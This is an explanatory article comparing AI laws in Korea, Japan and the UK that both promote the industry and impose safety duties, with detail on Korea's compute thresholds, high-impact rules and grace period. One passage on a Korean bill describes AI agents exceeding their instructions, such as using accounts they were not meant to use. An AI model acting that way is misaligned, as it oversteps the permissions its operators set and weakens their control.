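# Laws that combine AI industrial promotion with safety duties

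## Laws that promote AI and regulate its risks: background

Several governments now use one law or strategy both to build up a national AI industry and to limit the harm that AI can do. South Korea's parliament passed such a law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Japan's parliament passed one in May 2025. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but it pursues both aims through the duties of its existing regulators and through a government institute that tests advanced models. All three cases raise the question of whether one law or strategy can both promote an industry and restrain it where needed.

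Promoting AI and regulating its risks can support each other. A hospital may buy a diagnostic system sooner if the law requires someone to check it first. But the two aims also compete for officials' time, and they sometimes conflict directly, as when a ministry must decide whether to fine a company it has subsidised.

### What counts as a combined law

A combined AI law is a statute or official strategy that both supports the AI industry and sets duties meant to limit AI risks. A safety duty is a legal obligation on a company or public body to find, reduce, disclose or report such risks. A law that supports the industry without safety duties is industrial policy. Korea also has a law of this second kind, a special act on AI data centres. The journalist 박 (2026) reports in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* that the detailed rules the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) set out for the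 act in November 2026 exempt data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid. The rules also let officials handle a project's permits in one batch.

A pure safety statute imposes duties on AI developers without offering them support. For example, an act might require developers to test whether large models can help with weapons. Exempting companies with fewer than fifty staff would reduce the burden on small firms, but the act would still be a pure safety statute because it would give nobody a grant, a data set or time on a computing cluster. Under Korea's combined law, the AI Basic Act, a startup can get support without being exempt from the law's duties because of its size. The article list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes special support for small and medium enterprises, while Lee (2026), in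 *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, points out that the duties apply to companies of any size.

Japan's AI Promotion Act is a borderline case under the definition. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the purpose clause covers only promotion, aimed at better lives for citizens and a sound economy. Article 3 mentions risks such as crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The clearest safety duties fall on the government, which must issue guidelines and analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights. The Act does not require companies to assess their own models, but it still qualifies because a safety duty can bind a public body. Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* also presents the law as a way to promote innovation while responding to risks.

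### Framework laws

Korea and Japan both wrote their AI laws in a form that their lawyers call a basic law. Korea's law is known in English as both the AI Framework Act and the AI Basic Act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, follows Korean guidelines in using "framework act", though its translator notes that "basic act" is more literal. Japan's statute does not have "basic" in its title, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes it as a basic law because of its structure.

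A law of this type states principles, creates bodies and leaves the detail to later decrees and plans. In Japan, a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister drafts an AI basic plan, which sets out what the government will do. The cabinet then adopts the plan. Of the 28 articles in Japan's Act, only Article 7 lays down responsibilities for businesses.

Korea sets the details through more levels of rules. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks in AI systems above a computing threshold set by presidential decree. A ministerial notice then sets the methods and reporting deadlines, and guidelines add examples and forms. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft package that would give a company seven days to report after a serious incident.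 Parliament does not need to vote on any of these details, which is convenient when the technology changes every few months.

It also gives the ministry considerable power over what the law means. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that MSIT used its rulemaking to change whom the law protects. For example, when a company uses AI to screen job applicants, the ministry reads the law as making that company a "user" whom the software's supplier must protect, while most of the law's protections don't cover the applicant. Park, a law professor, belongs to the presidential council that wants the Act amended, so this is a critic's account, but the reading comes from the ministry's own guideline.

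Framework laws also accumulate amendments. In November 2026 the same council decided that ministries should revise the AI Basic Act and other existing statutes before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Separate legislation will cover defence and security, which the Act leaves out.

### Four kinds of obligation

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software. Parliament could impose a binding duty on the company to test whether the model can attack computer networks and to send the ministry the results within thirty days. The company would be in breach of that duty if it missed the deadline.

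If the law said "must endeavour to test" instead of "must test", Norvane would have a duty to make efforts. If it planned the tests but lost its two security engineers and never ran them, a regulator would struggle to show a breach. The Future of Privacy Forum describes such clauses as common in Japanese legislation. Korea's Act also has one, though most of its other provisions are stricter. Under Article 35, companies must "endeavor" to assess in advance how high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights. High-impact AI means systems used in listed sensitive fields such as lending, hiring or health care. According to Park, a company that does not try to make the assessment faces neither an order nor a fine.

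If Norvane had a statutory duty to cooperate with the government's AI measures, it would not know at the outset what it had to do. The duty would require nothing specific until an official asked for something, perhaps the results of those network tests. Article 7 of Japan's Act imposes this kind of duty. In the official translation, businesses "must cooperate", while research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor" to. The law firm Hogan Lovells nevertheless interprets the business duties as non-binding in its *APAC AI Monitor* (2025). The Act has no penalties, so the stricter wording for businesses is not backed by a fine.

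Finally, Norvane might make a voluntary commitment, such as agreeing to lend its model to a state laboratory for two weeks before release. It could decline to renew the agreement the next year. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced models by agreement with their developers.

These categories describe a company's obligations but do not predict how it will behave. A firm may ignore a mandatory duty that nobody enforces, and it may keep a voluntary promise because it values the relationship.

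### Frontier models and the use of compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Laws that classify AI by field of use work poorly for frontier models because the same model can draft a contract, summarise a medical file and write code that breaks into a server. A list of sensitive fields is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the model itself is, which is the main reason for giving frontier models separate rules.

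Governments worry, among other things, that AI could help people with cyberattacks and weapons. On 18 November 2026, a Japanese government working group addressed both dangers in an outline for revising the AI Promotion Act. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), providers of advanced AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks, or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, would have to take safety measures and report to the state. In Korea, members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that one of them would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety.

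Another of those bills deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. An agent can go beyond its instructions, for instance by using an account it wasn't meant to use. The bill would require companies to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

Nobody can measure these dangers directly in a model that does not exist yet. A legislature that wants a duty to begin early therefore needs something a company can count in advance, and the usual choice is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. More training compute has, over many years, generally produced more capable models, and a developer has to know the approximate figure beforehand because it has to book the chips. A common rule of thumb for standard designs is

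training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10²⁶ operations. That is the figure in Korea's decree for high-performance AI, the class of systems that bear the duty in Article 32.

The 10²⁶ figure is a total number of operations. Lee describes it as a number of operations per second, an easy mistake because the two have almost the same abbreviation, but the draft decree as quoted in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* refers to "cumulative computation used for learning". Fifty thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach a total of 10²⁶ in about 23 days. Performing 10²⁶ operations every second would take a hundred billion of those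 chips, so a threshold set at that rate would apply to nobody.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Park thinks that Korea's threshold should be reconsidered because models now owe much of their ability to the computing they do while answering, which a training total leaves out. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Korea's guidelines offer several ways to calculate the total, Baker Botts notes, and two methods could put a model on different sides of the threshold. The total is even harder for outsiders to determine. The figures that Park cites for two American models, 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, are projections by the research group Epoch AI.

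Korea's decree covers a system only if it reaches the 10²⁶ threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and carries a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The last two tests can exempt a large system that is harmless, but a dangerous system below the threshold is still not covered.

### Six questions for reading an AI law

Six questions help to establish what an AI law does, because its title and a ministry's summary are poor guides to its content. What purpose does the law state? Does it bind companies, regulators or only the government? What triggers the duty, for example the size of a model, the field of use or an official's request? How binding is the duty? What is the sanction for a breach? Who enforces the law? This last question matters even more if the same body is also supposed to help the industry grow.

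The United Kingdom's approach has to be pieced together from several sources. In a 2023 white paper, which Park quotes, the government promised to regulate "based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications", and so left AI to the existing regulators. Those regulators also have a "growth duty", which legally requires them to consider economic growth when they regulate.

| Question | Korea: AI Basic Act | Japan: AI Promotion Act | United Kingdom: existing regulators and UK AISI |
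|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Human rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness | Better lives and a sound economy through AI | Regulation that favours innovation and looks at outcomes |
| Whom it binds | Companies that develop AI or supply AI products and services | Mostly the government; businesses under one article | Regulators; model developers only by agreement |
| Trigger | Training compute plus further tests; listed fields of use; generative AI | Business use or development of AI, then a government measure | A regulator's existing powers; an agreement to test |
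| How binding | Mostly binding duties, with one duty to make efforts | Duty to cooperate | Growth duty binds regulators; model testing is voluntary |
| Sanction | Corrective or suspension orders; fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | None at present | Penalties under existing laws; none for declining a test |
| Enforcer | MSIT, which also supports the industry | No enforcement body; a cabinet headquarters coordinates policy | Existing regulators, each in its own field |

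Japan may soon change its AI law. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Under the working group's earlier outline, penalties would apply only to companies that ignore a reporting duty or an order, and the rules would also cover foreign companies.

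### Two opposed expectations

Supporters of combined laws expect safety rules to help the industry. They argue that people and companies hesitate to use technology they distrust, so rules that make AI safer, or at least make its risks visible, should speed up its adoption. Japan's Cabinet Office starts from the facts that the country lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens are anxious about the risks. These facts fit the argument, but the Cabinet Office does not claim that the anxiety causes the lag. Cost, a shortage of skilled staff or lack of need could also hold back adoption, and safety duties would do little about those.

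Sceptics expect promotion to take priority over safety, because an authority responsible for an industry's growth has reasons to write mild duties and enforce them late.

Lee records that industry finds Korea's law too burdensome and that civil society groups find its protections too weak. Both complaints could be correct, since a law can load small firms with paperwork and still do little for the people whom AI harms, so criticism from both sides does not necessarily show that the law is balanced.

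Park offers a more political explanation for the pairing, that MSIT put promotion and regulation into one bill so that each camp would have something to vote for. Ministry officials hinted informally that they could not have won over activist groups and progressive lawmakers without the regulatory part. These hints are weak evidence, and Park reports them partly from personal involvement. If they are right, though, it is a mistake to judge Korea's safety duties only against the stricter ones that a separate safety law might have contained. The ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, and without the bargain Korea might have had no such duties.

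## Binding safety duties beside industrial support: Korea's AI Basic Act

Park believes the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) put promotion and regulation into one bill to win over two camps. The AI Basic Act still puts them in separate chapters. Chapter III supports the industry, and Chapter IV deals with ethics and trust. In MSIT's list of the Act as amended in January 2026, Chapter III has 17 of the 46 articles and Chapter IV has 10. The remaining 19 cover definitions, the bodies that make AI policy, and the rules on funding, investigations and penalties.

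Lee reports that Korean lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes industry. Chapter III, on industrial promotion, alone contains 37 per cent of the articles. The software trade association BSA lists Articles 31 to 36 as the ones that impose obligations on AI businesses. Counting all the others as promotion gives 40 articles, or 87 per cent, which matches the lawmakers' figure but treats the definition of AI and the list of fines as industrial support. Counting articles is also crude, since Article 34 contains five separate duties while Article 26 only concerns an industry association. 양승엽 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, seems to describe the Act more fairly as a mixture of the European emphasis on fundamental rights and the American emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

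### Purpose, council and plan

Article 1 combines both aims in one sentence. In CSET's translation, the Act is meant to protect rights and dignity and improve the quality of life, "while strengthening national competitiveness by establishing essential regulations". Read literally, this makes the regulations a way of becoming competitive. The article does not rank the two aims for cases where a safety measure costs the industry money, so the ministry has to settle those cases when it writes the detailed rules.

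In a release on the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) wrote that it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" and had kept to the minimum necessary requirements. It also tried to avoid duplication, so a company that meets its duties under certain existing laws, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met the matching duties under the Act.

Chapter II creates the institutions. The president chairs a national council on AI strategy, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Overview and Key Takeaways* (2026). Article 6 provides for a master plan. The council and MSIT issued the current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), in February 2026 for 2026 to 2028. Its goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It lists twelve strategic fields, including computing infrastructure, AI models, talent, defence and culture.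 None has safety in its name. The closest is "AI regulatory innovation", a phrase that in Korean policy usually means removing obstacles for business. Lee counts 99 tasks and 326 recommendations in the plan, so some safety work may well fall under other headings.

The chapter also provides for an AI Policy Center to support strategy and an AI Safety Institute to evaluate risks and develop standards. The government opened the safety institute in November 2024, a month before parliament passed the Act, but the policy centre still did not exist when Lee wrote in July 2026.

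### What the industry receives

Chapter III begins with what most AI developers need. Article 13 covers support for developing AI technology and using it safely, Article 14 covers technical standards, and Article 15 covers training data. The longer second part is about companies, workers and places, with separate articles on small firms, start-ups, regional clusters, facilities for trying out new products, data centres and the supply of skilled workers. CSET highlights the incentives meant to attract foreign AI experts.

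Officials arrange this support, and the amounts depend on the budget. The Act therefore doesn't specify how large a grant a company might get, although it does specify the maximum fine. Lee mentions two sums from early 2026, a science and technology fund of 763.2 billion won (about $503 million) and 8.6 trillion won (about $5.7 billion) for research into strategic technologies. Both programmes cover more than AI and are separate from the Act.

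The government has addressed computing capacity in a separate law. Article 25 of the AI Basic Act deals with data centres in general terms. According to 전자신문 (2026), in *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차*, the more concrete special act on AI data centres, which the government promulgated on 9 June 2026, introduces a time limit for permit decisions in addition to the batch permits and the power-grid exemption.

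The promotional and protective parts of the Act overlap a little. Article 30, in the trust chapter, covers support for verifying and certifying that AI is safe, so a company can get public help with safety work. Article 28, in the same chapter, gives companies a legal basis for setting up their own ethics committees, which remain a form of self-regulation.

### The promotional amendments of 2026

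Parliament has added three new articles to the original Act of January 2025, all in Chapter III. They cover help with the cost of using AI products, support for AI research institutes, and institutions for securing AI technology. Chapter III now has seventeen articles, up from fourteen, while Chapter IV still has ten.

The government promulgated the latest amending law on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Some changes applied immediately, including the restructuring of the national council, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Others had to wait for changes to the decree. *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026) reports that since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, and people the law treats as vulnerable in their access to AI have been eligible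 for support. The ministry's draft decree included women returning from career breaks and farm workers in that group.

Priority consideration improves a supplier's chance of winning a contract but does not guarantee one. It could also increase the number of systems that need careful supervision. The Act's list of high-impact uses includes decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as checking whether somebody qualifies for a service. If an agency buys software to make those decisions because the law encourages it to consider AI first, the Act's protective rules will apply to another system.

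On 13 October 2026 the Cabinet approved another amendment, not yet in force, that will require those who carry out government projects to supply the AI training data they produce to AI Hub, a public data service. Both 연 (2026), in *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*, and 김미정 (2026), in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*, say the Cabinet passed it, and neither mentions a vote in the National Assembly. The Korean Cabinet normally considers a government bill twice, first before submitting it to the Assembly and again after the Assembly has passed it, before promulgation. The ministry expects the amendment to apply from April 2027, six months after promulgation, which fits the second review better than the first.

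The contractors running a project may withhold data if they judge that sharing it would expose trade secrets, infringe privacy or copyright, or endanger national security. A presidential decree will define these grounds. Since the contractors make the first judgement, a loosely worded decree could let companies keep most of the data they consider valuable out of AI Hub. According to 김미정, MSIT has run AI Hub since 2018 for universities and small firms that cannot collect enough data on their own, and by the end of 2025 the service offered 945 data sets from government projects.

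The data amendment creates a binding duty in order to promote the AI industry, so a binding rule in the AI Basic Act does not necessarily serve safety.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The safety duties fall on developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and on AI-using operators, which use AI obtained from a developer to provide products or services. One company can be both. In an article for the privacy association IAPP, Andrew Eichen explains how MSIT's guidelines divide these duties between developers and operators, and notes that the guidelines interpret the law but are not binding.

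The transparency duty in Article 31 is the one most companies will encounter first. It applies to the operator that deals with the user. Before someone uses a service built on generative or high-impact AI, the operator must give notice that the service uses AI, unless this is already obvious. The notice can appear on the product, in the manual, in the terms of service or where the operator provides the service.

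Operators must also label what generative AI produces. A chatbot that shows text only in its own window can put the label in the interface. If users can download or share the result, the result itself must carry the label. The operator may use a machine-readable mark, such as a hidden watermark, but must then also tell the user once in a form that a person can notice. Deepfakes, meaning artificial sound, images or video that people could easily take for real, must always carry a notice that people can perceive. Under the guidelines, a video should show a logo throughout. Artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice.

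A label protects viewers from deception but does much less for the person in the picture. Lee gives the example of Grok, a model from the American company xAI. In January 2026, Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would have required xAI to label such an image, and a correct label would have satisfied the transparency duty. A victim has to rely on other laws, including the criminal law on sexually explicit deepfakes.

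### High-impact AI

The Act places heavier duties on high-impact AI because of what people use it for. It lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add others by decree. Before deployment, an operator assesses for itself whether its system is used in one of these areas and, if so, whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The operator keeps a record of the assessment and may ask MSIT for confirmation, although the ministry's answer would not bind a court.

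The second step can exclude many systems from the high-impact category. In most areas, the guidelines consider what a person does with the output. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with real authority examines its recommendation and makes the decision, but it is more likely to qualify if the person approves whatever it recommends. This distinction is sensible but hard to check from outside. A hospital administrator who overrules the software twice a year might be reviewing every case carefully and finding that the software is usually right, or might not be reading the files.

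Companies whose systems do qualify have five main duties under Article 34:

- They must have a plan for finding, analysing and treating risks.
- As far as technically feasible, they must be able to explain the system's results, its main criteria and, in outline, its training data.
- They must protect users, for instance by testing the system and handling complaints.
- A human being must be able to supervise the system and step in.
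- They must document all of this and keep the documents for five years.

Developers and operators divide these tasks by what each can control. For example, the developer designs an emergency stop, and the operator makes sure its staff know how to use it. An operator that has not materially changed the system can adopt much of the developer's work on risk, explanation and user protection, but it is still responsible for its own human supervision and documentation. Operators can also become developers. The guidelines give the example of a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, a description that would fit many ordinary software firms in 2026.

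Critics on both sides dislike the definition. Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would leave gaps, Lee reports, while companies complain that they cannot tell whether the duties apply to them. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objects to the method as well. It proposes replacing the plans and documents in Articles 33 to 35 with measurable results set by each sector's ministry. A bank regulator could then judge a lending model by how often it makes certain errors, regardless of its paperwork. That would be a better test where officials can agree on the measure, but it is hard to think of a suitable one for an explanation to a rejected applicant or a rare failure at a nuclear plant.

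### The bank that builds its own software

A lawyer could argue that the Act does not apply at all to a bank whose engineers build a model to screen loan applications, even though the high-impact list names loan assessment and the bank therefore seems clearly subject to the full set of duties.

The argument depends on the word "provide". To count as a developer, a business must develop AI and provide it, but the bank provides loans and keeps the model to itself. An AI-using operator must provide AI products or services using AI from a developer, but the bank's customers receive loans, and its model has no outside developer. The bank could conclude that it is neither kind of business. If so, it would not have to tell applicants that a model had screened them, and they would have trouble contesting a decision without knowing where it came from.

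강지원, a lawyer at the Korean firm 법무법인 태평양, described this reading at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that 강 said the wording leaves room to argue that in-house AI is exempt, though 강 did not claim that it is, and that the law should close this gap.

Several points support the opposite reading, that the law covers some internal use of AI. Cooley describes the second kind of business as one that provides "products or services that incorporate AI", and a loan that depends on a model's score arguably fits that description. According to Eichen, a company that develops a model and uses it to serve customers can be both developer and operator under the guidelines. The guidelines exclude internal use for experiments, testing or reference, which would be odd if all internal use were already outside the law. Eichen also thinks the duty to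 give notice applies to companies that use high-impact AI behind the scenes to provide a service.

The drafting history is less helpful to applicants, because a bank could cite a waiver in the draft decree of September 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the draft waived an obligation, apparently the duty to notify users, where an operator uses AI internally.

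On balance, the reading that includes the bank is more convincing, because parliament is unlikely to have named loan assessment only to exclude lenders that write their own software. But MSIT's guidelines cannot settle the matter in court, and a bank's lawyers will probably argue for the other reading. They could also argue that the system may fall outside the high-impact class if a loan officer looks at the score and makes the final decision. 강 pointed out that someone would then have to establish how much the score had influenced the officer.

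If the lender bought the software, the supplier would clearly be a developer that provides AI and would owe the developer's share of the duties. The applicant, who has the most at stake in the loan, would still have the weakest position, as in the other arrangement. Their protection could be limited because MSIT interprets the supplier's "user" as the company that buys the system, an interpretation Park criticises as applied to hiring software.

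### Article 32

Article 32 applies regardless of a model's field of use. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials presented it as the first legal safety duty for frontier AI anywhere. That may be true among individual countries, but the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had started to apply five months earlier, in August 2025.

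The statute itself is short. According to the paraphrase in ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*, companies must address risks across the AI's whole life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Most of the substance comes from the ministry, and Eichen gives the fullest account of it.

A developer must first identify risks from errors, bias, security weaknesses and misuse, as well as systemic risks, meaning dangers that extend well beyond one customer. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Under the guidelines, it must document the assessment and update it every quarter. That is a short interval by the standards of most safety law, but a developer might release several versions of a model in that time.

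In the assessment, the developer considers how severe and how likely each risk is, how often it could arise and how manageable it would be. The assessment group must include people from several disciplines and be independent of the teams that develop, sell and market the system. This may be the most valuable requirement in the procedure, because it gives somebody inside the company the task of objecting to a planned release date. The group's independence is limited, however, because its members have the same employer as those teams and may well hold stock options in the company too.

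The developer then mitigates risks in order of severity and likelihood, and more serious risks need approval at a higher level. After putting a measure in place, the developer must assess the risk again to see whether the measure worked. For example, if testers find that a model can write working attack code and the developer adds a filter, the guidelines require the testers to try again with the filter on.

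The duty continues after release. A developer must decide in advance what counts as a safety incident, watch for early signs, and have a trained team ready to respond. Examples include dangerous outputs, the exposure of personal data, a major malfunction and loss of control over the system. The developer must notify MSIT within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, report on its first response within seven days, and report on the resolution within fifteen. The draft package that Baker Botts summarised mentioned only the seven-day deadline.

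The developer must submit its documents on risk management and incident response within three months of determining that a system meets the criteria. If a later change increases the risk, or somebody discovers a new risk, the developer must send more documents within a month. Eichen describes no step at which MSIT has to approve the model. A company could release a model in the first week and send its documents in the twelfth, so Article 32 gives the ministry information about frontier models but does little to delay their release.

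The developer that trained the model carries the duty. A company that uses the model in a product takes on the duty only if it modifies the model substantially, for example by further training that alters its risks or by integrating it with a high-impact system. Lee notes that one system can then fall under both regimes. A frontier model that decides on loans would need the Article 32 programme for the model and the Article 34 measures for the lending.

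The Act applies to AI developed abroad if it affects users in Korea. Under Article 36, a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative there if it had total revenue above one trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue above ten billion won, or at least a million average daily users in Korea. The representative answers questions from the Ministry of Science and ICT and deals with safety reports. A foreign developer below all three thresholds could still owe the duties in Article 32 without having a representative in Korea to answer the ministry's questions about them.

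### The three conditions

Article 32 applies only to systems that meet all three of the decree's conditions, on training compute, technology and risk. The compute figure is 10²⁶ operations, which Lee and Eichen both mistakenly give as operations per second, while Cooley gives the correct unit.

The other two conditions require judgement, and what counts as "state of the art" also changes with time. A model that qualifies in 2026 may be well behind the best ones in 2028, and its developer could then argue that Article 32 no longer applies, even though the model would be as capable of helping with a cyberattack as it was at release. Defences might have improved by then, which would be a reason to relax the duty, but the age of the technology is only a rough guide to whether they have.

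According to 안, the sponsors of one of the August 2026 amendment bills argue that the present Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety management for high-risk models. This argument overlooks Article 32. It is more accurate for a dangerous model that fails one of its three conditions, because the article then does not apply to that model.

### Working out which side of the line a model is on

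The rule of thumb for training compute includes a factor of six because training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

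The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This model exceeds that threshold but falls well below Korea's. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

The formula needs care with sparse models, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. For those, the number of active parameters is the one to multiply. A sparse model with a trillion parameters could be below both lines:

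| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Training compute | EU presumption (10²⁵) | Korea's first condition (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all active | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, all active | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

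The formula also leaves out training after the main run, unless someone adds it. Developers now often let a model attempt large numbers of problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Both producing the attempts and learning from them take compute. Since the draft decree referred to cumulative computation used for learning, at least the learning part should count, and a developer that entered only the tokens from the main run would undercount. The first model in the table would need another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach Korea's threshold, almost 1.8 times what its main run took, which is a lot of extra training but no longer implausible.

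Park says the total leaves out the computing a model does while answering, which can be roughly estimated. The same 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard question, it performs about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, and those operations may be why it finds a flaw in someone's server.

ITIF would drop the compute criterion entirely because, it argues, compute does not reliably predict risk. It wants Korea's AI Safety Institute to test models after deployment, track failures and incidents, and publish its findings. ITIF is right about prediction, but developers have the advantage of knowing the compute figure in advance. Testing after deployment would give a far better picture of the actual model, but only once the public has it. That may be soon enough for biased hiring software, but it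 may be too late for a model that can break into a power company's network. Korea could use the compute figure to decide which developers prepare early, and the institute's tests to bring in smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The present conditions cannot cover those smaller models, because a model must meet all three, including the compute criterion.

### Which models fall under Article 32

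Some models very probably meet the first condition, including Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 if the projections Park cites are right. Neither model was new when the Act took effect, and the projections do not show how MSIT would apply the other two conditions.

*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) surveyed frontier rules around the world in mid-November 2026, ten months after the Act took effect. It set out Korea's three conditions but named no model that MSIT treats as falling under them and no developer that had submitted results. This is only weak evidence that nobody has filed, because developers send the Article 32 documents to the minister and Eichen mentions no duty to publish them. A frontier developer can therefore meet its duty in full without the public learning that it has one. Companies with high-impact AI, by contrast, have to post the main parts of their risk and user-protection measures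 on their websites, so a Korean bank customer may be able to read how a lender manages its loan software.

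## Grace periods, fines and corrective orders: Korea's first year

In 2026, a frontier developer could have ignored Article 32 at little financial risk. The AI Basic Act took effect with a grace period, which MSIT promised would last at least a year. Some summaries of the Act mention only a pause on fines, while others say the ministry paused investigations too.

### What a grace period leaves in force

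No part of the AI Basic Act was in force for a year after the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, so companies could lawfully ignore its duties until then.

Once a duty is in force, a company that ignores it breaks the law, even if the authority has promised not to fine anyone. Officials can still demand the company's files and order it to change its product. If they also hold off on investigations, they normally won't look for the breach or order the company to fix it.

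Some duties, such as Article 35's duty to make efforts, have no sanction, so the end of the grace period will not make them easier to enforce.

Korea's main safety duties have been in force since January 2026, without routine investigations or fines. The day before the Act took effect, the government confirmed that the Act and its decree would enter "into full force", according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The duties have some practical effect even while the ministry refrains from routine enforcement. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the supplier to comply with Korean law and can complain under the contract if it doesn't.

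### What the ministry deferred

The summaries conflict largely because the ministry changed its plan. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that investigations and corrective orders would remain possible during the grace period and that only fines would be deferred. On 29 October the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary committee that he was considering deferring investigations too, to ease the burden on start-ups. Lawmaker Hwang Jeonga wanted start-ups and venture companies to have three years without investigations or fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

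In its press release of 12 November, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period "for administrative fines for at least one year" and did not extend it to investigations. But it said it was still collecting opinions on how the period should work and how long it should last.

The ministry announced the final arrangement on 21 January 2026. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry deferred both investigations and fines for at least a year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, which is the American government's advice to exporters, describes the same arrangement. The November text was therefore provisional, and the January announcement is the better guide to what applied in 2026. Cooley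 correctly mentions the deferral of fines but omits the deferral of investigations.

The ministry kept an exception for extremely rare cases of serious harm, which it would still investigate. Digital Today lists these as deaths, human rights violations and national damage. It is less certain that a fine could follow, because the International Trade Administration applies the exception to both investigations and fines, while Digital Today mentions only investigations.

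This exception suits some parts of the Act better than others. If a company forgets to label a cartoon, officials can ignore it with little harm. But Article 32 is meant to make developers find and reduce dangers before anyone is harmed, so waiting for a death before checking a developer's risk assessment defeats much of its purpose. Bae had also justified the idea by citing the pressure on start-ups, but the deferral as announced had no size limit, so it protects the largest American developers as much as a Korean company with eight employees.

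### From breach to fine

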